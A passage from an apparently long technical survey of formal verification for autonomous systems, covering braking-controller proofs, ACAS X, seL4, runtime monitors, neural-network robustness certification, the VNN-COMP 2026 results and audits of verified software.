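    { a := −b   ∪   ?(2b(m − x) ≥ v² + (A + b)(Aε² + 2εv)); a := A };
    t := 0;
    { x′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1   &   v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ε }
  }* ]  x ≤ m
```

The first line contains the assumptions. A car at speed v needs v²/2b metres to stop, so v² ≤ 2b(m − x) means it can still stop before the sign. Inside the loop, the controller may always brake, but may accelerate only if the test after the question mark is true. The car then moves for at most ε seconds, without reversing. The conclusion, x ≤ m, means the car never passes the sign.

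Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s, brakes at 5 m/s², accelerates at 2 m/s² and chooses between the two every 0.5 seconds. If it accelerates, it cannot brake for the next 0.5 seconds, in which it covers 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 metres and reaches 21 m/s. Braking from 21 m/s takes another 21²/(2 × 5) = 44.1 metres. The car therefore needs 54.35 metres to stop, which matches the test in the formula, (400 + 7 × 20.5)/10 = 54.35.

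The invariant is v² ≤ 2b(m − x), "the car can still stop in time". The proof goes as follows:

1. **Start.** The first line of the theorem assumes the invariant.
2. **A cycle of braking.** While the car brakes, v² falls by 2b for every metre covered. The right-hand side, 2b(m − x), falls by the same amount, so the inequality stays true.
3. **A cycle of acceleration.** After t seconds the speed is v + At and the car has covered vt + ½At² metres. Putting both into the invariant and rearranging gives 2b(m − x) ≥ v² + (A + b)(At² + 2vt), where x and v are the values at the start of the cycle. The right-hand side grows with t, so the worst case is t = ε, and that is exactly the condition the controller tested before it accelerated.
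4. **Conclusion.** Since v² is never negative, 2b(m − x) cannot be negative either, and so x ≤ m.

At 20 m/s, the car may accelerate when it is 60 metres from the sign. At 50 metres it has to brake, and it stops after 40 metres, 10 metres short. If it starts less than 40 metres away at that speed, the condition in the first line of the theorem is false, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the car will stop in time.

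The proof covers any driving program that obeys the test, whether it is cautious, aggressive or a neural network, because it does not depend on why the car accelerates or brakes. It also holds for any values of A, b and ε that meet the assumptions, so a lorry manufacturer could use it with a lorry's figures.

Suppose that rain reduces the real braking to 3 m/s² while the controller still assumes 5. With 54.35 metres left, the controller allows acceleration. Half a second later the car is travelling at 21 m/s with 44.1 metres left, but it now needs 21²/(2 × 3) = 73.5 metres to stop. It overruns by 29.4 metres and passes the sign at about 13 m/s, or 48 km/h. Even if it had braked at once, it would have passed the sign, because stopping would have taken 66.7 metres.

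The theorem is still true, because it applies only to cars whose brakes deliver b. If b had been set to 3, the same proof would have covered this car, and the controller would not have accelerated with less than 83.75 metres left.

The proof depends on other assumptions besides grip. Fulton and colleagues name three that fail in real autonomous systems: that the system already has the positions of the relevant objects, that the designers know what every other road user might do, and that the equations of motion are accurate enough. For example, the theorem represents the stop sign's position as a number, m, but a real car has to compute it from camera images or other sensor data.

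### Collision advice for aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed ACAS X to warn pilots of collisions. The system tells them to climb, to descend, or to avoid doing either. It chooses this advice by interpolating between scores in a table that divides the possible situations into more than 29 million regions. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) judged a direct proof about this table intractable, so they worked out in which situations each piece of advice is safe, proved that result in KeYmaera X, and compared the table with it. Versions of ACAS X that use a neural network need other methods.

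The property is that two aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. If the advice meets the proved condition, this holds for every way of following it, including climbing faster than the advice requires. The theorem assumes that:

- there is only one other aircraft, which flies in a straight line and climbs or descends at a constant rate;
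- the pilot's own aircraft keeps a steady horizontal course;
- the pilot starts to comply within a stated time and changes vertical speed at no less than a stated rate, typically a quarter of the acceleration of gravity.

The researchers wrote the proof steps by hand, and most of their effort went into simplifying arithmetic with 18 variables.

They then checked the advice in each of the 648 billion situations stored in the table, which took a cluster with 480 processor cores about eight days. In about 15 billion of the 196 billion situations with no earlier advice in force, the advice failed the condition although safer advice was available. Many of these failures were harmless, because ACAS X avoids disturbing pilots early and often strengthens its advice later. When the researchers allowed for one later correction, between 32 million and 899 million failures remained, depending on how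 quickly and strongly they assumed the pilot would react. Even these may not all be dangerous, because the researchers proved that their condition is sufficient for safety but not that it is necessary.

Some were real faults. In one, an aircraft is climbing at 33 feet per second, and another is 600 feet above it, descending at 25 feet per second. They will pass each other in 20 seconds. If both keep their vertical speeds, the first climbs 660 feet and the other descends to 100 feet above the first's starting height, so they pass 560 feet apart. But ACAS X advises the first pilot not to climb. If the pilot levels off at a quarter of gravity, the aircraft gains only about 70 feet and passes some 30 feet below the other, unless ACAS X changes its advice in time. The ACAS X team had already found the same behaviour in simulations and was correcting it.

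The theorem covers a continuous range of positions and speeds, but the researchers stress that the comparison with the table is a test of 648 billion points. The comparison gives no guarantee for the interpolated values between those points, and it assumes that ACAS X knows the exact position and speed of both aircraft.

Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, dropped the assumption that the other aircraft flies straight. They treated the encounter as a game in which the other pilot may make the worst possible move within set limits. They proved that the first pilot always has a manoeuvre that avoids a collision, provided the other aircraft is no more manoeuvrable than the first pilot's own. The earlier theorem covered every way of following the advice, while this one guarantees only that a safe response exists,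 and the pilot still has to choose it.

Engineers also change their models, and a proof about the old version does not automatically cover the new one. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) addresses this by attaching proofs to the changes, and ACAS X is one of its examples. The condition for safe advice has two forms. One refers to every future moment and makes the intention clear, but is too slow to evaluate in an aircraft. The other splits the situation into cases and is quick to compute but harder to understand. A proof linking them lets a reviewer study the clear form while the aircraft runs the fast one. The example uses the simplest ACAS X model, in which advice must be safe without any later correction.

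### A verified kernel in a helicopter

Theorem proving also works for software that involves no physics. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes its central theorem, which is that everything the kernel's 10,000 lines of C code can do matches an abstract specification. This rules out many common programming errors, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. Further theorems show that a program cannot change or read another program's data without permission. For some processors, the proof extends from the C code to the binary code the machine runs.

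According to Lin's blog summary of the original project, the verification took about 11 person-years, compared with 2.2 for writing the C code. The proof was about 200,000 lines long, and invariants took up about 80 per cent of the effort.

The seL4 project publishes the limits of its proofs. It warns on its website that formal proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". According to the site, the proofs assume that the assembly code, the start-up code, the hardware and any devices with direct access to memory behave correctly. The theorem about reading data does not cover timing channels, which leak information from one program to another through how long operations take. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists protection against timing channels, and a version for several processor cores, as work in progress.

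The best-known use of seL4 in an autonomous vehicle is Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself. In 2013, professional hackers working for DARPA, the US defence research agency, broke into the original version and could have crashed it or sent it anywhere. Boeing's engineers then rebuilt the software of its mission computer, which handles the camera and communication with the ground. They put the camera software, which they did not trust, in a separate compartment running Linux and relied on seL4 to isolate it from everything else.

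In February 2017 the helicopter flew with a safety pilot on board while under attack from rogue camera software and from a virus on a USB stick. The hackers had all the code and documentation, and the project had given them full control of the camera compartment. They took over parts of the system, but the helicopter kept flying safely. In 2021 DARPA invited hackers at the DEF CON conference to take over a small drone with the same protection, and by seL4's own account they also failed.

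These attacks tested the real hardware, which the proof assumes works correctly. But the theorem covers only the kernel and parts of the code that connects the components, and the argument that the whole mission computer is therefore secure is informal. The communication software was written in a language that prevents memory errors but does not guarantee correct behaviour. Radio jamming was out of scope, and none of the theorems concerns flying.

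### Checking the model while the system runs

A proof about a model shows that a car is safe only if the model fits the car, and someone has to show that it does. Platzer points out that renaming the file bouncing-ball.kyx to car.kyx and proving it again would not make any car safer. ModelPlex, a method by Mitsch and Platzer, does part of the checking while the car is driving. It derives conditions from the verified model and proves them correct, and a small program called a monitor checks whether the sensor readings meet them.

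ModelPlex compares each measurement with the previous one and tests whether the model allows that step. Monitoring the safety property itself would be useless, because by the time it fails the tank has overflowed or the car has passed the sign. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which verifies a set of safety rules for self-driving cars, explains why the ModelPlex check works. The proof shows that every state the model can reach from a safe start is safe, and the monitor shows that the model could have produced the latest state, so the latest state is safe.

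ModelPlex produces three monitors. For the braking car they would work roughly like this:

| Monitor | What it checks | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Controller monitor | The car is about to brake, or to accelerate with enough room left | Discard the command and brake |
| Model monitor | The last change in speed and position matches the equations, within a tolerance | Brake, because the proof may no longer apply |
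| Prediction monitor | No deviation up to a stated size could make the car unsafe in the next cycle | Brake now |

How much of the guarantee remains depends on what went wrong. If the driving program gives a bad command on a dry road, the guarantee still holds in full, because the monitor replaces the command with braking and the proof covers braking. Engineers can therefore put a monitor around a component they cannot verify. Fulton and colleagues put one around a program that learned to play the video game Road Runner. Their system located the objects on the screen and blocked unsafe moves, though they had no proof that it would find every object.

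On a wet road, the model monitor may detect a problem only when the car can no longer stop in time. When the car in the example starts to brake from 21 m/s, the model predicts 18.5 m/s after half a second, but the sensors measure 19.5. The monitor detects the difference straight away, but the car has 34 metres left and needs 63 to stop. The fallback is to brake, which the car is already doing. Mitsch and Platzer's method guarantees a safe fallback only if engineers can say in advance how far reality may depart from the model. Without such a limit, the monitor gives an early warning but can't guarantee that the fallback is safe. A manufacturer that wants a guarantee in the rain has to allow for braking as weak as 3 m/s² from the start, and accept that the car will drive more cautiously on dry roads too.

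Monitors also need some tolerance, since no real object follows the equations exactly. Platzer's monitor for the bouncing ball would reject any real ball, because real balls lose speed at each bounce. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to sensors with measurement errors. The conditions also use exact real numbers, which computers can only approximate. A tool called VeriPhy closes this gap by turning the verified model into machine code through a chain of proofs.

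### What the theorem gives to whom

Theorem proving gives an engineer a formula to design with. If the controller in the braking example acted every 0.25 seconds instead of every 0.5, the car would need 47.1 metres instead of 54.35. The engineer can weigh that 7-metre reduction against the price of a faster computer without a new proof.

An operator gets a list of conditions to check. Suppose a taxi fleet's cars detect obstacles from 80 metres away. That is enough at 20 m/s on a dry road but not on a wet one, where a car needs 83.75 metres to stop. Limiting the speed to 19 m/s in the rain reduces the distance to 76.4 metres. The operator can work this out without following the proof, but needs the formula and a measured figure for wet braking, which a brochure that promises "provably safe braking" does not provide.

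A passenger cannot measure the grip of the road and has no say in the value of b. The passenger's protection depends on whether the manufacturer chose a cautious value, whether the operator keeps the brakes and tyres in the condition that value requires, and whether the car slows down when it rains. The theorem also leaves out some dangers, such as a collision from behind when the monitor suddenly applies the brakes, because the model contains only one car.

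## Proofs that a neural network's decision survives small input changes

A real car has to find the stop sign from the braking example in camera images. It usually does this with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numerical parameters set by training. Nobody has a formula for "this image shows a stop sign", so researchers cannot prove that the network is right. They can sometimes prove the narrower claim that its output stays the same when the input changes slightly. This is worth proving because changes too small for a person to notice can completely change a network's output (Ladner and Althoff, 2026, *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*).

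### What a robustness certificate covers

A robustness certificate is a proof about one input x and one size of change ε:

for every x′ within distance ε of x, decision(x′) = decision(x)

The inputs x′ within that distance form the ε-ball around x. Testing can't cover them all. A 32-by-32-pixel colour image has 3,072 brightness values, and if each can change by up to two steps in either direction, the ball contains about 10²¹⁴⁷ images.

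The meaning of ε depends on how one measures distance:

- The maximum distance (L∞) is the largest change to any single number. With ε = 2/255, every brightness value in an image may shift by up to two steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, all at the same time.
- The Euclidean distance (L2) is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. It allows a large change to a few pixels or a small change to many.
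- Some specifications let only certain pixels change, and limit the change to each.

Whoever writes the specification chooses ε. In research, this is often the designer of a benchmark, a set of test problems for verification tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how several designers chose ε. Those of a power-grid benchmark tuned it so that a simple attack would not find a counterexample. Those of an image benchmark set it to 1/255 and removed images that were too easy to attack or to verify. These are sensible ways to make a contest hard, but they don't reflect how much noise a car's camera produces. A manufacturer also has a reason to choose a small ε, since a certificate for 2/255 implies one for 1/255 but not the reverse.

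### A certificate worked out by hand

Take a network with two inputs and three simple calculations:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
y = h₁ − h₂

ReLU keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The car brakes if y > 0. At the input (1, 0.5), h₁ is 1.5, h₂ is 0.5 and y is 1, so the car brakes.

To certify this decision under the maximum distance, interval propagation replaces each number with a range and carries the ranges through the network:

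| Quantity | Range for ε = 0.1 | Range for ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| x₂ | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 1.3 to 1.7 | 0.9 to 2.1 |
| x₁ − x₂ | 0.3 to 0.7 | −0.1 to 1.1 |
| h₁ | 1.3 to 1.7 | 0.9 to 2.1 |
| h₂ | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0 to 1.1 |
| y | 0.6 to 1.4 | −0.2 to 2.1 |

The lowest possible y is the lowest h₁ minus the highest h₂. For ε = 0.1 this is 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6, which is above zero, so the car brakes for every input in the ball. For ε = 0.3 it is 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2, so the method fails to prove that the car brakes for every input in the ball.

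Yet the decision is also safe for ε = 0.3. When x₁ is at least x₂, y equals (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is at least 0.4 because x₂ is at least 0.2. When x₁ is smaller than x₂, h₂ is zero and y equals x₁ + x₂, which is also above 0.4. The true minimum is therefore 0.4. Interval propagation did not find this minimum because it combined the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, even though no single input produces both, since the first needs x₁ = 0.7 and the second needs x₁ = 1.3.

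In this network the interval bound is 1 − 4ε, so the method can prove the decision only while ε is below 0.25, although the decision holds up to 0.5. A buyer who compares two products by their certified ε may therefore be comparing the developers' verification tools as much as the networks.

### Incomplete and complete methods

Interval propagation is sound, meaning that any decision it certifies is stable, but it is incomplete because it can fail to certify a stable decision. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) calls such failures false alarms and attributes them to bounds that include outputs the network can never produce. Given enough time, a complete method always finds a proof or a counterexample.

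One way to reduce false alarms is to keep track of how the quantities depend on the inputs. In the example with ε = 0.3, x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.1 and 1.1, and over that range the straight line 0.917 × (x₁ − x₂ + 0.1) never falls below h₂. Replacing h₂ with this line gives

y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − 0.917 × (x₁ − x₂ + 0.1) = 0.083x₁ + 1.917x₂ − 0.092

The right-hand side is smallest at x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.2, where it is 0.35. This is close to the true minimum of 0.4 and enough for a certificate. Most leading tools compute bounds of this kind or use zonotopes. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) defines a zonotope as a centre point plus a fixed set of directions in which one may move by a limited amount.

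Branch-and-bound makes such methods complete for ReLU networks. If the bounds are too loose to prove the property, the tool splits the problem into parts and tries again on each. Suppose it splits the ball at x₁ = 1 and uses plain intervals on each part. For x₁ from 0.7 to 1, they give a lower bound on y of 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. For x₁ from 1 to 1.3, they give 1.2 − 1.1 = 0.1. Both bounds are positive, so plain intervals complete the proof after one split, though they failed without it.

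The tool can also split on a ReLU by treating positive and negative inputs as separate cases, since the ReLU is linear in each. In this example, only h₂ needs splitting. With n such units there can be 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Good bounds eliminate most of them early.

Solver-based methods write the whole network as equations and conditions, then use a general-purpose solver to search for an input that changes the decision. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the decision is certified. For ε = 0.6, the solver would find an input that changes the decision, such as (1, −0.1), where y is −0.2 and the car does not brake. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) describes these methods as requiring a lot of computation, which is why tools such as PyRAT compute bounds first.

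### Certifying a vote over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing doesn't analyse the inside of the network at all, so it can handle much larger ones. The system makes many copies of the input, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each, runs the network on all of them and takes the most common answer. If the network gives that answer with probability at least p_A, and any other answer with probability at most p_B, then the winner of the vote stays the same within a Euclidean distance of

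R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution; for example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. The formula works because a small change to the input moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds overlap heavily and the vote can't change much. Setting p_B to 1 − p_A shortens the formula to R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A). With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1 and σ = 0.25, a p_A of 0.9 gives a radius of 0.32, and 0.99 gives 0.58.

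Nobody knows p_A exactly, so the developer estimates it by sampling. If the network classifies all of 1,000 noisy copies as "stop sign", the developer can state with 99.9 per cent confidence that p_A is at least 0.9931, which gives a radius of 0.62. If 100,000 copies all agree, the radius grows to 0.95. Spread evenly over a 32-by-32 colour image, a distance of 0.62 is a change of just under three brightness steps per value.

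The guarantee is therefore probabilistic. If a manufacturer issues 10,000 certificates at this confidence level, up to about ten may be wrong. The certificate also applies only to the vote, so it does not cover a car that runs the network once per image to save time.

### From Reluplex to the 2026 competition

Aircraft collision avoidance was an early test for complete methods. One version of ACAS Xu, the member of the ACAS X family for unmanned aircraft, computes its turn advice with 45 small networks. Each has 300 ReLU units, five inputs that describe the encounter and five outputs that score the possible advice. In 2017, Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of these networks with a solver called Reluplex. It first treats the network as a set of linear equations, then repairs the ReLU conditions one by one, splitting into cases only when repairs fail. The properties cover whole ranges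 of flight situations rather than small balls around single inputs.

According to Ladner and colleagues, the original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property within a limit of 116 seconds each, many in about two seconds. They proved that the property holds in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47, where the network can produce an output that the specification forbids.

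The 2026 competition had 3,373 problems in its main track. α,β-CROWN, a tool that combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound on graphics processors, solved 3,164 of them, or 94 per cent. It also won in 2025, when the field was smaller and the main track had 16 benchmarks instead of 24 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Vibecheck came second in 2026 with 92 per cent. Its developers had the AI system Claude write it over two months. PyRAT came third with 79 per cent. SuperSimple, a tool kept basic to show what non-experts can achieve, solved 46 per cent.

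These are the winner's results on some of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Problems | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision advice | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence filters for chatbots | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Images in 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
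| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGGNet-16 image recognition | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

How hard a problem is depends on the network's design as well as its size. The tool proved all 18 problems for the largest network but solved 62 per cent of those for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. The problems for the largest network altered anywhere from a handful of pixel values to all 150,528. Transformers, the design behind language models, multiply quantities that depend on the input by one another, and straight lines approximate such products poorly.

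A problem counted as "solved" may also rest on a false proof. If two tools disagree, the judges accept the reported violation as long as it comes with a valid counterexample, so a false proof counts as correct if nobody refutes it. On the small vision transformers, a tool called ACT scored 200 out of 200, while the overall winner scored 123. The designers had removed most images with known counterexamples, so this benchmark was unlikely to expose a false proof, and the judges had marked ten of ACT's answers on other benchmarks as incorrect. The winner also had one incorrect answer, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples.

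Most proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In a benchmark of 50 problems on adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs and PyRAT reported 17 counterexamples. These add up to 51, so their results must conflict on at least one problem, yet the judges penalised neither tool. Under the rules, a counterexample that is valid only within a small numerical tolerance earns full marks but does not overturn a proof. Attackers can exploit the difference between exact and rounded arithmetic.

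### Cameras and language models

Among the perception results, those on driving tasks are the most discouraging. The traffic-sign benchmark tests nine images at five values of ε each. No tool proved any of the 45 cases, and the winning tool found a change that alters the recognised sign in 36 of them. The benchmark uses compact networks with parameters restricted mostly to +1 and −1, so the result may not hold for other designs. Results were better for object detection, where the winner proved 66 of 72 problems in which at least one box in the output must keep identifying the same object. But that benchmark uses a much smaller network in place of the detector's main part, and its images are 52 by 52 pixels, far coarser than a car's camera records.

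Developers can train networks to be easier to certify, but this makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues include figures for networks trained with recent methods on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. With ε = 2/255, one network classified 83.5 per cent of the test images correctly, and the tool certified 66.0 per cent as both correct and stable. With ε = 8/255, the figures for the same design fell to 57.2 and 35.5 per cent, and a network that makes so many errors would be of little use in a car.

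Language models pose a different problem because text consists of separate words. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token texts, and *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that treats the model as a black box may have to try them all. Researchers therefore usually work with embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, and try to prove that the decision stays the same within a small distance of them.

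In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) report what they believe is the first end-to-end verification of a language model with 124 million parameters, the small version of GPT-2 from 2019. The guarantee covers input changes up to a size ε, which was only 3 to 7 per cent of the distance to the nearest other word, so it doesn't extend to any other sentence. Part of the calculation also relies on an error estimate from samples, multiplied by a safety factor, rather than a proven bound. On a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, the method took about 45 minutes per sample.

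Actual word changes are much larger. Ladner and Althoff found that replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next-word prediction in 21 per cent of cases. They applied verification to individual layers because the tools do not yet scale to the full model. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that solvers and bound-based methods can so far handle only small networks, but predicts that proving individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters.

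A more practical option is to verify a small network that screens what goes into the large one. The sentence filters in the competition do this to recognise when a user asks whether a chatbot is human and to catch risky medical questions. For each sentence, the designers generated paraphrases, drew the smallest box around their embeddings and asked for a proof that the filter classifies everything in the box the same way. The winner proved this for 39 per cent of the boxes and found counterexamples in the rest. Each counterexample is a point in the box and may not correspond to any sentence a person could type.

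### Keeping a whole system inside a safe set

A certificate for a network covers one decision at one moment, but a passenger's safety depends on a long series of decisions, each of which affects what the car sees next. Forward invariance is a property of the whole system. It means that if the state starts in a safe set, it never leaves, as long as disturbances stay within a stated limit.

A car must stay within 0.5 metres of the centre of its lane. At each step the steering removes a fifth of the current error e, the car's distance from the centre, and wind then pushes the car sideways by a distance w of up to 0.1 metres, so the next error is 0.8e + w. If the error is at most 0.5 now, it will be at most 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.5 at the next step and at every later step. The strip within 0.5 metres of the centre is therefore forward invariant. If the wind can push the car by 0.12 metres, the calculation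 gives 0.52 and the guarantee fails.

Unlike a robustness certificate, this result lets the steering command change constantly, as it should, while the car's position stays safe. A network could have a certificate for every image on the route and still steer the car slowly off the road, because small errors can add up even if each decision is robust.

Reachability analysis computes the states a system can reach, step by step. If the car starts within 0.2 metres of the centre, its error can be up to 0.26 metres after one step, 0.308 after two and 0.346 after three, and this limit approaches 0.5 without exceeding it. When a neural network does the steering, the tool alternates between bounding the network's output and bounding the motion that follows. These bounds are usually wider than the true range, and the excess grows with each step, so such proofs often cover only a limited time.

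Control barrier functions avoid computing the future states. Engineers choose a function h that is zero or more exactly when the state is safe, and require the controller to keep its rate of change at or above −γh, for some positive number γ. The closer the state gets to the edge, the more slowly h may fall, and at the edge it may not fall at all. For the car approaching a stop sign, the invariant from the braking proof gives h = 2b(m − x) − v². Its rate of change is −2v(a + b), and solving the condition for the acceleration a gives

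a ≤ γh/(2v) − b

At 20 m/s, with braking of 5 m/s² and γ = 1 per second, a car 60 metres from the sign may hold its speed but not accelerate. At 50 metres it must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more, and at 40 metres it must brake fully. A small program, like ModelPlex's controller monitor, can apply this limit to whatever a neural network outputs. Disturbances such as rain shrink the safe set, because b must be the weakest braking expected, as in the earlier proof. Cano Córdoba develops related filters, called shields, that also allow for delayed sensor readings, and uses these shields to prevent collisions in simulated cars.

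The 2026 competition included a neural network that controls a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, moving in two dimensions. The designers also trained a function V that acts like a measure of energy. If V falls in every state where it lies between two values, it cannot rise past the upper value, and the drone settles towards the centre. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 80 problems, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. The network has only 275 parameters, and a small network trained to imitate the equations of flight computes the drone's motion. Someone still has to show that this imitation is close enough to a real drone.

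Like the braking proof, these proofs assume that the vehicle's position and speed are known. A benchmark on aircraft taxiing replaces the camera with an image generator in an attempt to include perception in the proof. The generator's inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The steering network then receives the generated image. Ladner and colleagues report proofs for 59 of 60 properties, each stating that the steering output stays close to a simple formula. Engineers can then reason about the formula, as long as the real runway looks like an image the generator could produce.

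### From a stable decision to a trustworthy one

A stable decision can be wrong, so a robustness certificate that a developer presents as evidence of safety does not prove that the car is safe. The CIFAR-10 network with 83.5 per cent accuracy misclassifies about one image in six, and some of those errors will be stable. A network that outputs "drive on" for every image is perfectly robust for any ε. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, which counts only decisions that are both correct and stable. Measuring it requires the correct answer for each image, which no one has in advance for the images a car will encounter on the road.

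Certificates also cover only the inputs that someone chose to certify. If a tool certifies 66 per cent of 10,000 test images, it should certify roughly 65 to 67 per cent of new images that resemble them, but this is a statistical estimate rather than a proof. A car could in principle compute a certificate for each image as it drives. But leading tools take two seconds for many of the tiny ACAS Xu networks, and a car at 20 m/s travels 40 metres in that time, so it could use only the fastest and least precise methods.

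The ε-ball leaves out most of what goes wrong on a road. If thin fog replaces 10 per cent of each pixel's brightness with that of a light grey (200), a black pixel rises from 0 to 20, ten times the change that ε = 2/255 permits. If the camera turns enough to shift the image by one pixel, a pixel on the edge between a black and a white area can change by 255. A pedestrian who steps into the road changes thousands of pixels, and the decision should then change. Enlarging the ball doesn't solve this, because a large enough ball contains images that call for different decisions, and a certificate for it would prove that the network gets some of them wrong.

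One reply is to define the set of changes by what happens in the world. A semantic perturbation varies something like an angle, the amount of fog or the position of the camera, and the set contains the resulting images, rather than every image made by changing pixels independently. The 2026 competition had a benchmark in which a trained generator slants handwritten digits, and the best tools settled all 72 problems, 64 of them with proofs. In another benchmark, which moves a camera around a room, the winner proved 93 of 100 problems, but the movements were as small as a hundredth of a millimetre or a quarter of a thousandth of a degree. Vibration would move a camera on a car much further than that. Using a generator also adds an assumption, since a proof about generated fog covers real fog only if the generator can produce images like it.

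Researchers have also tried to prove properties that don't depend on chosen inputs. The ACAS Xu properties cover large regions of flight situations, and a benchmark called cersyve requires forward invariance over the entire range of states in several control tasks. Three tools settled all 12 cersyve problems, with six proofs and six counterexamples, for systems with two to six state variables. This works because six numbers can describe the state of a simple vehicle, but nobody has a comparable description of all the images a camera might record.

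Global robustness, the subject of the work on differential zonotopes, requires the network's decision to stay the same within the ε-ball around every input. No useful network whose inputs vary continuously can meet this requirement literally, because any network that gives more than one answer has a border where a small change alters the decision. In the hand-worked example, the car brakes at (1, 0.05) but not at (1, −0.05). A workable definition has to make exceptions, for instance for inputs on which the network's scores are nearly tied. A buyer would then need to know how often a car encounters these exceptions on its own routes.

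Fulton and colleagues argue that the most important properties of a vision system concern what happens over time. For example, a pedestrian who walks behind a parked van still exists, and a lorry cannot jump sideways between two frames. Tools for controlled systems can express such properties but work best with a few variables. Tools for image networks handle thousands of inputs but check only one frame at a time.

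## What audits found in systems described as verified

Several teams have looked for defects in software that its developers had already verified. They audited compilers, server programs, a file compressor and cryptographic libraries rather than vehicles, but autonomous systems contain the same kinds of software. The audits record exactly where each defect lay.

### Compilers and a file compressor

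If a compiler is faulty, a proof about a program's source code may not hold for the compiled program. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, spent three years testing compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random programs. Nobody knows in advance what a random program should print, so they compiled each one with several compilers and compared the output. If one compiler's result differed from the rest, that compiler was probably wrong. They reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

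One of these compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved that its main stages preserve a program's meaning. The proof did not cover the front end, which reads the program, and the first errors were there. In one case, a program tested whether −1 is less than or equal to a value that can only be 0 or 1. This is always true, but the compiled program treated it as false. Five other errors were similar. Two more came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. An instruction that reserves memory has only 16 bits for the amount, too few for the 44,432 bytes that one program needed. The model left out this limit, so the proof was valid for a processor with a wider field than the real one. The next tool in the chain rejected the oversized number.

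The team found no bugs in CompCert's proved middle stages, which rearrange a program to make it faster, but found bugs in the middle stages of all the other compilers. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to some of the front end, and about six years of processor time spent testing the version under development found no more cases of wrong code. Csmith did not generate programs with features such as text strings or fractional numbers, so the tests provide little evidence about how compilers handle those.

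A test from April 2026 had a similar result. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a compression library, together with proofs in the proof assistant Lean. One theorem states that compressing and then decompressing any file smaller than a gigabyte returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a researcher removed the proofs, so that they would not discourage the attacker, and set the AI system Claude to break the code. About 106 million test runs produced no memory error in the Lean code itself, but they did expose two bugs elsewhere:

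- The part that opens archives had no theorems. It crashed when a 156-byte file claimed to contain several exabytes of data.
- Lean's runtime, the support code that every compiled Lean program uses, adds 24 bytes to each request for memory. If the request is the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps round to 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes and lets the program write far more than that into them.

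The runtime bug affected every version of Lean up to that point, and therefore programs that had nothing to do with compression.

### Servers that keep copies of data

Distributed systems keep copies of the same data on several servers so that the service survives if one of them crashes. The protocols that keep the copies consistent are hard to get right. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three verified research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They read the code and tested it with lost and repeated network messages, interrupted disk writes and other faults. They found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols, although they had searched for protocol bugs for more than eight months.

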